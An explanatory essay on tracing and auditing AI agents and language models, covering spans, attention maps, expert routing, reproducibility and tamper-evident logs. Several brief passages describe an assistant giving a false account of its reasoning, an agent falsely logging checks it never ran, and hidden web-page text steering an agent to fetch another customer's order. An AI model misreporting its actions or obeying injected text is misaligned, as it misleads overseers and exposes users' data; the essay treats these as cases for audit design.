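# Logs, audits and attention maps as tools for inspecting large learned systems

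## The parts of a learned system and the questions an inspector asks

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Large language models are the best-known kind, and companies now build them into assistants that plan, search and act. The source code of such a system explains little of what it did in a given run, so people who have to explain its behaviour use logs of the run, maps of the numbers inside the network, audits, and experiments in which they change one part and run the system again.

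Suppose an online shop runs an assistant made of four parts. A planner breaks each question into steps, a memory stores order records, a search tool fetches web pages, and a writer composes the reply. A customer asks when her parcel will arrive. The memory returns a record that gives Thursday as the delivery date, the search tool returns a carrier's general page on weekday deliveries, and the writer composes a reply promising delivery on Thursday. The parcel arrives on Monday. The warehouse had moved the shipment two days earlier, and nobody had updated the record.

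The shop will want to know what happened, meaning which steps ran, in what order and on what data. A complete log might answer that question but not the ones that follow. It is harder to determine which part caused the wrong date, because the stale record seems responsible, but the planner would have caught the error if it had looked up the carrier's tracking page. The shop will also want to know what an action was for, such as why the planner sent a general search and skipped the tracking page. "Why" can refer to several things here, from a goal to a quirk of training. Finally, someone has to be accountable for the broken promise, and only a person or a company can be.

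### Parts of a system

Here, a "module" is any part of a learned system that an inspector can observe or alter separately. In a system built from networks, the planner, memory, search tool and writer are modules. So are agents, which are language models that run in a loop, call tools and act on the results. Engineers chose and named these modules and set the boundaries between them, so an inspector at least knows what each was meant to do.

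A trace is the record of one run through such parts. It contains the inputs, messages, reasoning text, tool calls and results, in order. Many tools store it as a tree of "spans", a format from OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software. *A^2E* (2026), which describes an auditing tool for agents, defines a span as one operation with a start time, an end time, a status and some context. The top span represents the whole run, and links between parent and child spans show how one operation led to another. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) recorded separate spans for agents, model calls, tool calls, memory, delegation between agents and the decisions of safety filters. A typical run had between tens and a few hundred spans, and one representative run of a database assistant had 64.

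An engineer can learn more from a request's path through an ordinary web service than from its path through a system of agents. *Agent System Operations* (2026) describes a refund request that passes from an agent that applies the refund policy to one that calls the payment interface and then to one that verifies the result. Language models generate much of what passes between these agents, so the content can differ from run to run, and a useful trace has to record it as well as the route. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes a similar gap in older standards for recording where data came from, which don't fully cover things such as memory items, generated claims or the stated reasons for a tool call.

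The parcel case shows one way a trace can mislead an inspector even when every call succeeds. The memory lookup returned a record, the search returned a page, and a dashboard would show no errors. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives a nearly identical example of a delayed failure, in which a stale memory record at step 3 causes an error at step 18. It adds that standard spans do not record how fresh a memory is.

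A trace may include chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. That text may not describe how the model actually produced its answer.

An audit is an examination of a system or its records against a stated standard, preferably by someone who did not build or run the system. Auditors need an audit trail, a protected record from which an outsider can reconstruct who or what took each action, when, and under whose authority. A trace that engineers keep for debugging is not enough for an audit.

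Explaining each part of a system does not automatically explain the whole. In *Accountability Layers*, Gilpin (2023) distinguishes an explanation of one subsystem's behaviour from a system-wide explanation, which chains the local reasons together. Working with self-driving cars, she proposes that subsystems communicate in a common symbolic language so that the chain can be translated for a person. It is reasonable to ask this of a planner and a search tool, but the parts inside a neural network exchange long lists of numbers that nobody designed to express reasons.

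### Parts of a network

Most current language models are transformers, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each position on its own. The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes

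softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The head first multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value for that position. Q is the table of all the queries, one row per position, and K and V are the same for keys and values. The small T means that the rows of K become columns, so that the product QKᵀ holds one score for every pair of positions, which measures how well the query at one matches the key at the other. The length of a key is d, 64 numbers in the original model, so the head divides each score by √d, which is 8. Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores because they tend to grow with d, and they suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where training barely changes it.

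Softmax turns each row of scores into shares between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing by the row's total. These shares are the attention weights, and the table of them is the head's attention map. Suppose a head is at the position just before the writer names a day, and its scaled scores for the earlier tokens "parcel", "Thursday" and "by" are 1, 2 and 0. The weights are about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. Multiplying by V then gives the head's result, a mixture of 67% of the value vector from "Thursday", 24% from "parcel" and 9% from "by". When a model generates text from left to right, it sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

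The attention weights give only the proportions in which the head mixes the value vectors, so they are not enough to conclude that the head "looked at" Thursday. The mixture's effect on the answer depends on what the value vectors contain, on a further learned matrix that combines the heads, and on every later layer. Some weight may also fall on an attention sink, a token (often the first) that receives a large share regardless of its meaning.

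The feed-forward part multiplies its input by a matrix, sets negative numbers to zero or applies a smoother variant of that step, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Many recent models replace it with a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and runs only a few. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) write the layer's output as y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), where x is the input vector, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is the router's weight for that expert, which is zero if the expert is not run.

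A router log lists the experts that ran but doesn't show which of them mattered. Herbst and colleagues point out that an expert can run and still output a vector close to zero. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's output as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and calculated how much each expert contributed to each feature. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model that runs 8 of its 128 experts per token, the largest router weight averaged 0.231 and the smallest of the eight 0.074. The largest share of a feature averaged 0.512 and the smallest 0.005, so a typical feature got about half of its strength from one expert and almost nothing from the least of the eight.

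### Parts that nobody designed

Engineers choose how many heads and experts a network has, but each one's function develops during training, which adjusts these parts only to improve the whole network's output. Nothing in that process requires a part to have a single function that a person could name.

Researchers have tried to find such jobs anyway. In *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) sort the heads described in the literature into four stages modelled on human thought, from recalling knowledge to preparing an expression. This catalogue is a useful guide, but a head may belong in several categories at once. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, an early and tiny language model, reading the ten features most strongly tied to each head.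 All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things.

They then tested one suspected head, 10.2, by ablation, which means removing or neutralising a part to see what changes. They built one set of texts in which the model had to copy a digit from earlier in the prompt and another in which it had to complete the random-looking end of a web address. Removing 10.2 harmed the model's predictions on both sets more than removing any other head in that layer. A person would be unlikely to group these two tasks together. This ablation result is firmer than the 90% figure, which is a rough estimate because it rests on human reading of a small sample of features in one old model.

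Researchers disagree even about what kind of job to look for in an expert. Herbst and colleagues labelled hundreds of experts automatically and concluded that they perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, rather than covering broad subjects such as biology. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, instead found a "standing committee", a small group of experts that receives most of the router's weight whatever the subject. They compared nine subject areas from a multiple-choice exam benchmark. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the sets of top experts for two areas overlapped by 0.87 on average, where 1 would mean identical sets. Zhuo and colleagues, studying the same model, report separate experts for Java and for front-end web code. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) starts from this disagreement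 and analyses single neurons instead of whole experts.

Some of the conflict probably arises because the studies measure different things. Wang and colleagues average the router's weights, usually at the last token of a question, and the ends of multiple-choice questions may look much alike in law and in chemistry. Zhuo and colleagues measure what each expert adds to the output, over a large body of text. A few generalist experts could take most of the weight while narrower experts supply particular features. For an inspector, a label such as "the Java expert" is therefore a hypothesis. Herbst and colleagues treat their own labels that way and recommend checking them by ablation.

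### Plausible and faithful explanations

A manager at the shop asks the assistant why it promised Thursday, and it replies that it checked the carrier's delivery schedule. The date actually came from the assistant's memory. The reply sounds right, and the trace contains a search that returned a carrier's page, but that page gave no date for this parcel.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, it may be worse than none.

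Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking. Someone who understood the model well enough to recognise a true explanation would not need one, so human raters can only measure plausibility. Showing that users make better decisions with an explanation does not establish that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would do better at their task, even though none of the highlights showed how the model reached its answer.

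Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might make models more interpretable as a side benefit, and some later researchers called it inherently interpretable. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a claim of inherent interpretability must be tested like any other. Because every explanation simplifies, a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They would therefore rather have researchers measure how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, than demand perfection.

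### Observing and intervening

Traces, router logs and attention maps are observations, because they record values from a system that ran undisturbed. In an intervention, the inspector sets a value and sees what changes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to distinguish the two. Association is on the lowest rung, intervention is on the next, and the top rung is for counterfactuals, which concern what a particular run would have produced had something been different. For an internal value h and an output y, an inspector who only observes estimates p(y | h), the probability of y among runs in which h occurred, while one who intervenes estimates p(y | do(h := h′)), the probability of y when the inspector sets h to h′. According to the paper, researchers often collect evidence of association but describe it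 in terms of intervention or counterfactuals.

An extra part in the shop's assistant shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose the shop adds an address checker, which runs whenever a customer has changed the delivery address and only corrects the postcode. In 200 orders, 40 customers change their address. For 30 of them the delivery date moves as well, the memory keeps the old date, and the assistant gives a wrong answer. For the other 10 the date stays the same. The counts look like this:

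| | Wrong date | Right date |
|---|---|---|
| Address checker ran | 30 | 10 |
| Address checker did not run | 0 | 160 |

The checker was active in every failure. The usual precaution of comparing failures with successes makes it look worse, because the assistant was wrong in 75% of the runs with the checker and in none of the others. The engineers then intervene by replaying the 30 failed orders with the checker switched off, and all 30 dates are still wrong. When they switch it back on and put the current date into the memory, all 30 come out right. The checker caused none of the failures. The change of address both triggered the checker and made the record stale, and the engineers could not have told from the counts alone which of these caused the wrong dates.

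An expert on the standing committee that Wang and colleagues describe would be easier to rule out as the cause of a failure, since it would also appear in nearly every successful run. Information inside a network can mislead an inspector in the same way. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns that a researcher may be able to read a fact from a model's internal values even though the model doesn't use it. The paper changes those values to test whether the model uses the fact.

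The parent and child links in a trace need the same caution. *A^2E* describes them as the causal organisation of a run, but they show only which operation called which, not whether the result of a call affected the answer. In the parcel case, the search has a valid parent link, but the writer would probably have promised Thursday even without the search.

Interventions have problems too. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that when one head serves several functions, removing it disturbs all of them, so the experimenter learns that the head matters but not what it does. A null result can also mislead if a second part would have produced the same error. For multi-agent systems, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looks for the decisive error, the step whose correction would have turned failure into success.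 Calling an error decisive is therefore a claim about a run that never took place. Testing that claim requires a copy of the system as it was at the time and, because language models vary from run to run, usually many replays. *Towards an Agent Operating System* observes that systems in live use rarely allow this. The shop may well have only one trace of one conversation, and a memory that someone has since updated.

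## What to record and how to keep the record trustworthy

The shop can explain its wrong delivery date only from what it recorded before the customer complained. By the time anyone looks, a clerk has corrected the memory record, the carrier has changed its page, and the supplier may have replaced the language model with a newer version. Engineers therefore have to choose the fields of a trace before they know which failure they will have to explain.

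### Fields and the questions they answer

| What to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The model requested and the model that answered | Which network produced this text? |
| Versions of the prompt, the agent and the tool descriptions | What instructions applied, and had anyone changed them? |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature and seed | How far did chance decide the wording? |
| The query to the memory, with the contents and age of each item returned | What information did the system have, and how old was it? |
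| Each tool's name, arguments and result | What did the system ask for, and what came back? |
| Parent and child steps, with times | Which operation started which, and in what order? |
| The permission used, and the person it was used for | Who had the authority for this step? |
| Verdicts of safety filters and approvals by people | Who or what let the step through? |

Temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token. A seed is the number a computer uses to generate its random choices.

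Some fields that look redundant are needed when something goes wrong. Providers often let a customer request a model by a general name, then choose which version to run. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard field names, gives "gpt-4" as an example of the requested model and "gpt-4-0613" as the one that produced the response. Only the second name identifies the network. Similarly, an order number leads an inspector to whatever the record contains today, so the trace needs the contents at the time of the lookup, or a version number that leads to them.

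### A sample record

The standard names for data recorded from AI systems all begin with "gen_ai", and they may still change. OpenTelemetry announced in a short notice, *Moved*, that it had transferred these conventions to their own repository. Wang (2026) dates the move to June 2026 in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article on the blog of the software company TrueFoundry. On 21 August the repository still had no official release, and the conventions were still labelled "Development".

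With these names, the shop could record two steps of the parcel conversation as follows. The identifiers are invented and shortened.

```
{"span_id": "b2", "parent_span_id": "a1",
 "name": "execute_tool order_memory",
 "start": "2026-09-22T09:14:02Z",
 "attributes": {
   "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
   "gen_ai.tool.name": "order_memory",
   "gen_ai.tool.type": "datastore",
   "gen_ai.tool.call.arguments": {"order": "7731"},
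   "gen_ai.tool.call.result": {"delivery": "2026-09-24"},
   "shop.record.updated": "2026-09-18",
   "shop.permission": "orders:read",
   "shop.on_behalf_of": "customer-5518"}}

{"span_id": "b4", "parent_span_id": "a1",
 "name": "invoke_agent writer",
 "start": "2026-09-22T09:14:05Z",
 "attributes": {
   "gen_ai.operation.name": "invoke_agent",
   "gen_ai.provider.name": "example_ai",
   "gen_ai.agent.version": "2026-09-01",
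   "gen_ai.request.model": "example-large",
   "gen_ai.response.model": "example-large-0815",
   "gen_ai.request.temperature": 0.0,
   "gen_ai.request.seed": 100,
   "shop.prompt.version": "17",
   "shop.content.ref": "store/7731/b4"}}
```

The first entry is the memory lookup and the second is the writer. Both have the whole run, a1, as their parent. The fields that begin with "shop." are the shop's own. OpenTelemetry's list has no attribute for permissions or approvals. It has one for a prompt's name, but none for a prompt's version or the age of a memory record. The "shop.record.updated" field would have given the engineers their first lead, since it shows that the record was four days old when the assistant used it.

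By default, the standard tools record much less than this. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises against capturing instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. Tool arguments and results are also opt-in. A default trace of the parcel case would therefore show that a memory lookup ended without an error, but it would not include the Thursday date or the reply to the customer. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* calls for recording the agent's version whenever it is available, but leaves the agent's standing instructions opt-in. An inspector would know that version "2026-09-01" ran but would have to find its instructions elsewhere.

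For live systems, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in a separate store with its own access rules and putting only a reference in the trace. The document did not yet define a standard way to write that reference, so the sample uses the shop's own field, "shop.content.ref".

### Permissions, approvals and changes between runs

A shop's AI assistant uses one account that can read every order in the database. Suppose a customer types a neighbour's order number and receives the neighbour's address. The log would correctly record that the assistant read the order, and the database would have allowed it because the assistant's account had permission. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

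Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, treat each tool call as the unit to authorise and account for. For each call they ask whose authority the system used, for what task, through which chain of delegation, against which endpoint and under what constraints. The chain can have five layers: the user, the company that runs the system, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tool. They keep this chain of authority separate from the history of the content that prompted the call. In the neighbour's case, the chain of authority is enough to find the fault. If a web page had contained hidden text telling the assistant to fetch the order, an inspector would also need the content's history to see that the request came from the page and not from the customer.

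Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, build much of this into the record itself. Each event in their system has eight fields:

- the action the model proposed
- the rules that evaluated it, with their verdicts
- any human approval
- the command that ran
- its effects
- the sources and environment behind it
- the versions of the code
- the agent that delegated the task

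Recording the proposed action separately from the executed one is useful because the software between a model and a tool may alter or block a request. One recommendation is that each approval carry a cryptographic signature tying the approver to that particular action, since anyone can type a name into a text field.

They leave out the model's chain of thought because it varies between models and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and providers may forbid customers to log it. But an inspector who later wants to know what an action was for would find that text useful, even though it is unreliable.

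A trace of one run also omits what happened between runs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose assistant answers questions about mortgages. Months after launch, a customer who followed the assistant's advice learns that the product does not suit her income. The bank must find out which version of the model was live when she got the advice, which prompt template and settings were in use, and who had approved them. In many companies, these facts are scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and emails.

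One proposal is to keep a single chronological log for the whole life of a system. Software adds an event when a training run starts, an evaluation finishes or a setting changes. People add approvals, waivers that permit a departure from the normal controls, and attestations, for instance that the company holds a licence for its data. Each human entry has an owner, a reason, a scope and references to supporting documents. All events share a few core fields, such as the actor and the identifiers of the model, dataset and deployment, so an auditor can filter the log for one model and read its history in order. An industry could add its own rules, for example that no deployment may appear in the log without an earlier approval.

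Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source library to show that this is feasible. It records training through a few extra lines in the training script, and its command-line tool lets a compliance officer enter an approval. They report no timings and no trial with real auditors, and they call for studies of how auditors and regulators use such logs. So far the evidence for the design is a working prototype and two imagined cases.

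### Why internal values are seldom stored

None of the records so far contains anything from inside the network, because that data is so large. For example, a model might have 80 layers, 64 attention heads per layer and vectors of 8,192 numbers, read a text of 8,192 tokens, and store each number in 2 bytes. Each head has a weight for every pair of tokens.

| What to store | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
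| All attention maps | 80 × 64 × 8,192 × 8,192 × 2 bytes | about 687 GB |
| One hidden vector per layer and token | 80 × 8,192 × 8,192 × 2 bytes | about 10.7 GB |
| The text itself | 8,192 tokens × about 4 bytes | about 33 KB |

In a model that writes from left to right, almost half of each map is zeros, so storing the maps takes only about 344 GB. That is still about ten million times the size of the text. Storage also grows with the square of the text's length, so a text twice as long takes four times the space. One map from one head takes about 134 MB. An engineer could reasonably keep a few, but she would have to know in advance which heads will matter.

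Most systems also never produce a finished map to save. FlashAttention, a widely used method of computing attention, never writes the table of weights to the graphics processor's main memory. Moving the table between main memory and the much smaller, faster memory next to the arithmetic units would take longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention instead loads the keys and values in blocks, uses each block while it is in the fast memory, and keeps only running totals.

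The head in the earlier example, with scores of 1, 2 and 0 for "parcel", "Thursday" and "by", shows why running totals are enough. The exponentials of the scores are 2.72, 7.39 and 1. After the first two tokens the method holds the sum 10.11, together with the vector 2.72 × v(parcel) + 7.39 × v(Thursday), where v is a token's value vector. The third token raises the sum to 11.11 and adds 1 × v(by) to the vector. One division at the end gives exactly the mixture of 24%, 67% and 9% that the softmax formula gives, and at no point did the program need a list of the three weights. (The real method also subtracts the largest score seen so far, which keeps the exponentials from growing too large, and corrects the totals when a larger one turns up.)

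The practical alternative is to store the 33 KB and recompute the rest when needed. An inspector reruns the same network on the same text, using a slower version of attention that writes out its weights for the heads she wants to examine.

### Why the same request can give different outputs

Recomputing seems to require that the same input produce the same run, but on shared servers it often doesn't. Part of the variation is deliberate, because above temperature 0 the model draws its tokens at random. Even fixing the seed only makes the same result more likely, according to OpenTelemetry's description of the seed field. But outputs also vary at temperature 0, where the choice of tokens should not be random.

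The variation starts with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 gives 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If the computer adds the two fours first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. A network adds up thousands of products at every layer, so a change of order can shift the last digits of a token's final score. The model usually still picks the same token, but when two tokens are nearly tied it may pick the other one, and all its later text then depends on that token.

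*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) rejects many engineers' explanation that a model's outputs vary because the graphics processor's parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order. Its test code multiplies the same two random 2,048 by 2,048 matrices 1,000 times, and the results are identical to the last bit. On his blog, Willison (2025) quotes the study's point that a model's forward pass usually contains no step in which threads add to a shared total as they finish.

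The load on the server does vary. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how many people are using the server at that moment. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the programs that run on the processor, called kernels, divide their long sums into different blocks for different batch sizes. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people sent requests at the same time. The batch size is in effect an extra input to the run, and a customer who rents the model cannot log it.

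The study's remedy is a set of batch-invariant kernels, which split each sum in the same way whatever the size of the batch. Three operations needed changing: matrix multiplication, attention, and a normalisation step that rescales each vector. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum with the same title as the study, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, summarises the main measurement. The researchers ran one prompt 1,000 times on vLLM, a common program for serving models, and got 80 different completions. With the new kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. The thread also reports that the new kernels were slower in one test, taking 42 seconds for a task that had taken 26.

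LMSYS has since built on this work by adding deterministic running to SGLang, another serving program. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues object that batch-invariant kernels require new code for every operation and slow down all requests, even those nobody needs to repeat exactly. Switching off batching would also solve the problem, but they report that the server then handles far fewer requests. A shop that answers questions about parcels is unlikely to accept either drawback on every conversation. It could reserve a deterministic server for investigations, but the original run would still have happened on an ordinary one.

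If the inspector only wants the internal values, she can avoid most of the difficulty by storing the reply as well as the prompt, then running the network once over both. The model chooses no tokens in this pass, so the text cannot change, and the attention maps should differ from the original ones only by rounding. In a mixture of experts, rounding could still make the router pick a different expert when two have nearly equal scores. She also needs the weights of the exact version that produced the reply. If the shop rents its model, it doesn't have these weights and depends on the provider to keep the old version.

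Experiments that change something and let the system continue are harder, because the model must write new text. Before the engineers conclude that a corrected memory record fixed the date, they should also replay the unaltered run several times to see how often the error recurs without the correction. They also need to feed the system the stored tool results instead of making live calls, because a fresh search would return the carrier's page as it is today.

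### Hash chains

Suppose the shop has kept a good trace, and the customer's lawyer asks how she can know nobody edited it. The usual tool is a hash function, written H, which turns any data into a short string of fixed length (32 bytes for SHA-256). The same data always give the same hash, even a tiny change to the data gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

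A hash chain links each record rᵢ to everything before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

The chain starts from a fixed value h₀, for which Ojewale and colleagues use the word "GENESIS". Take three records from the parcel case: r₁, the memory returned Thursday; r₂, the search returned the carrier's page; r₃, the writer promised Thursday. The recorder computes

- h₁ = H(h₀, r₁)
- h₂ = H(h₁, r₂)
- h₃ = H(h₂, r₃)

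and stores each hash next to its record. Later, somebody who maintains the memory changes r₁ to "the memory returned no date", so that the writer appears to have made Thursday up. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets a value for h₁ that does not match the stored one. The forger can replace h₁ as well, but h₂ depends on it and then fails to match, and after h₂ so does h₃.

If he can write to the whole file, he can replace all three hashes in well under a second, and the forged chain will be consistent. He can also delete r₃ and h₃, and the two remaining records will still form a valid chain. To catch either trick, the lawyer needs a copy of the original h₃ kept where the forger can't reach it. She can then check the entire log against that number, because no altered or shortened set of records will produce it.

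Ojewale and colleagues claim that an auditor who replays the hash chain can confirm that nobody altered or truncated the log. This claim is too strong for their prototype, which keeps plain hashes in an ordinary file. They do recommend signatures and outside timestamps for more demanding uses. Without such measures, the chain mainly protects against accidents and careless forgers.

The hash also depends on the exact bytes. Two programs may write the same record with its fields in different orders and get different hashes, which would look like tampering. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this with a binary format that fixes the order of the fields and how numbers are written.

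### Merkle trees and outside anchors

A chain is awkward for an auditor who is entitled to see one record out of thousands, because she needs the rest of the chain to check it. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing in pairs. For the three parcel records, the recorder first computes a = H(r₁), b = H(r₂) and c = H(r₃). Since three is not a power of two, it uses c twice, as the Agent Flight Recorder does. It then computes

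- left = H(a, b)
- right = H(c, c)
- root = H(left, right)

To prove that r₁ belongs to the log, the shop gives the lawyer r₁, b and "right". She computes a from r₁, then "left", then the root, and compares it with the root she already trusts. She learns nothing readable about the search or the writer's reply. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so proving one record out of 100 takes seven hashes, or 224 bytes, and proving one out of a million takes twenty.

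The root is the number to store outside the system, a step engineers call anchoring. The Agent Flight Recorder closes a tree after a set number of events, called an epoch. It hashes the tree's root Mₜ with the previous epoch's result, Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁), so that a missing epoch can be detected. It then publishes the 32-byte Rₜ and a pointer to the previous result on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain and no single party can rewrite. None of the events are stored on the blockchain.

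A blockchain is worthwhile when the parties to a dispute have not agreed beforehand on anyone to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for an internal audit. Two companies that agree on an auditor in advance may do better with a timestamping service or a shared public log, which are cheaper and simpler than a blockchain.

### What the recorder costs and what it caught

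Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their system mainly on synthetic workloads of up to 10,000 tool calls. The full version took a median of 47.6 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20.3 for plain text logging, and used 512 bytes of storage per event, compared with 272. A tool call over a network takes thousands of times longer. Closing an epoch took about 30 milliseconds, though a live system could do this in the background. On five real traces from a coding agent, with 38 events in all, the extra delay was about 14 microseconds. But an event of 272 bytes cannot hold a long prompt, so the storage figure covers the integrity machinery but not the space needed to keep the conversations.

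The price of anchoring depends on how often the recorder publishes. A forger who takes over the machine can still rewrite whatever it has recorded since the last anchor, so fewer anchors mean a longer unprotected stretch. For 100,000 events at one per second, the estimates are:

| Events per anchor | Unprotected stretch | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper chain built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
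| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured computation over 100 transactions on a test network but assumed the prices, which fluctuate a lot. Even if fees were ten times higher, most companies could afford the cheaper chain.

They also tested their own logs by editing, deleting or swapping entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. Plain logging caught none of these changes. The hash chain caught every swap and 90% of the edits and deletions, missing only those at the last event, which has no successor to expose the change. The 90% therefore reflects the choice of ten positions, since a chain would miss only the last event in a log of any length. Merkle trees raised the detection rate to 100%. These figures apply to a forger who leaves the later hashes alone, as the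 simulated one apparently did. If a forger recalculates them, detection depends on the anchor or on a copy elsewhere.

In a fourth attack, the operator keeps two complete histories and shows a different one to each auditor. Both histories are internally valid, and only the version of the log with outside anchors exposed the fraud.

The structured fields also made the log easier to search. In a simulated attack through a poisoned document, a text search of the plain log for the relevant safety check returned 79 entries, only one of which was correct. A query on the field for rule evaluations returned only the correct entry. The comparison somewhat favours the new system, because its designers wrote the queries and chose plain text logging to compare it with. Still, it suggests that well-chosen fields would help a company even if it never had to prove anything to an outsider.

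### False entries, missing entries and the place of the recorder

A valid proof shows that nobody changed an entry after a certain moment, but not that the entry was true when it was written. If an agent writes its own log, it can claim to have checked the carrier's tracking page when it did not, and the chain will preserve the false claim. Investigators did find falsified records in 2026. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept a related limit of their own system: once an attacker fully controls the machine, nobody can trust its new entries, and only the earlier ones stay safe.

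A proof also does not show that the log is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not one of their goals. Their chain of epochs reveals when a whole epoch is missing, but it cannot reveal a tool call that never reached the recorder, because such a call leaves no gap in the chain. Debugging traces are often deliberately incomplete, because engineers store only a sample of the runs to save money.

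For both reasons, the recorder must be out of reach of the system it records. The best place for it is a gateway, a separate program through which every tool call must pass. Surapani and colleagues want each call checked at the point of use, and the same checkpoint can record it. The gateway should hold the passwords for the tools, so that an agent that bypasses it cannot use them. The agent should not be able to write to the log or delete from it, and preferably neither should the engineers who run the agent. The library of Ojewale and colleagues is weak in one respect by this standard, because its training recorder is a line in the training script that anyone who can edit the script can remove.

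An outsider still has to trust that the gateway was running and unmodified. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest special hardware that signs a statement of which program it is running, so that a third party can compare that program with a published version. They leave this for future work and note that someone could still steal the signing key or find a way around the protected part. Meanwhile, an auditor can compare the log with records that other parties keep. If the order database counted 41 reads on a given morning and the log has 40, one read was not logged.

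### Privacy and the cost of keeping everything

Storage alone would rarely stop a company from keeping all the text. A million conversations of 33 KB take up 33 GB, although an agent that sends its growing history to the model at every step may multiply that by fifty or more. Full attention maps for the same conversations would take up about 687 million GB. Privacy is a stronger reason not to keep all the text, because customers type in addresses, details of illnesses and complaints about their neighbours, and a log that holds everything is an attractive target for thieves. Ojewale and colleagues advise companies to keep as little personal content as possible, to prefer descriptive data to raw text, and to log every access to the log. They also warn that companies could use such logs to watch their own staff.

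The same paper gives a reason to keep more. In both of its imagined cases, the problem is discovered months after launch. A company that deletes conversations after 30 days would know which version of the model was live and who had approved it, but not what the assistant had told the customer. Some laws also set minimum periods for keeping certain logs. One reasonable compromise is to keep versions, approvals and hashes for years and the text of ordinary conversations for a few months, and to extend the period for any run that moved money, changed a record or led to a complaint.

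Encryption makes the text less dangerous to keep. The Agent Flight Recorder can store the content of each event under its own key, while the log itself holds hashes and a few descriptive fields such as the tool's name and the time. To audit three events out of a thousand, the auditor gets three keys from the operator and can then read those events and check them against the anchored root. This works if the operator cooperates, but a court that obtains the key for a whole epoch can read every event in it.

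Encryption also lets an operator delete information from a log that nobody may alter. The operator destroys the key but leaves the unreadable text and its hash in place, so the chain remains valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that destroying a single event's key is not enough, because the operator can derive it again from the epoch's key. Their formulas derive the epoch's key from a master secret, so an operator who keeps that secret can restore everything. The researchers leave open whether such a deletion would satisfy European privacy law.

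The remaining hashes can also reveal what a deleted entry said. If the entry consisted of an order number and one of seven weekdays, anyone who knows the order number can hash all seven possibilities and see which one matches. The recorder can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and storing that number with the encrypted text so that both become unreadable at the same time.

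## How to read attention maps and routing records

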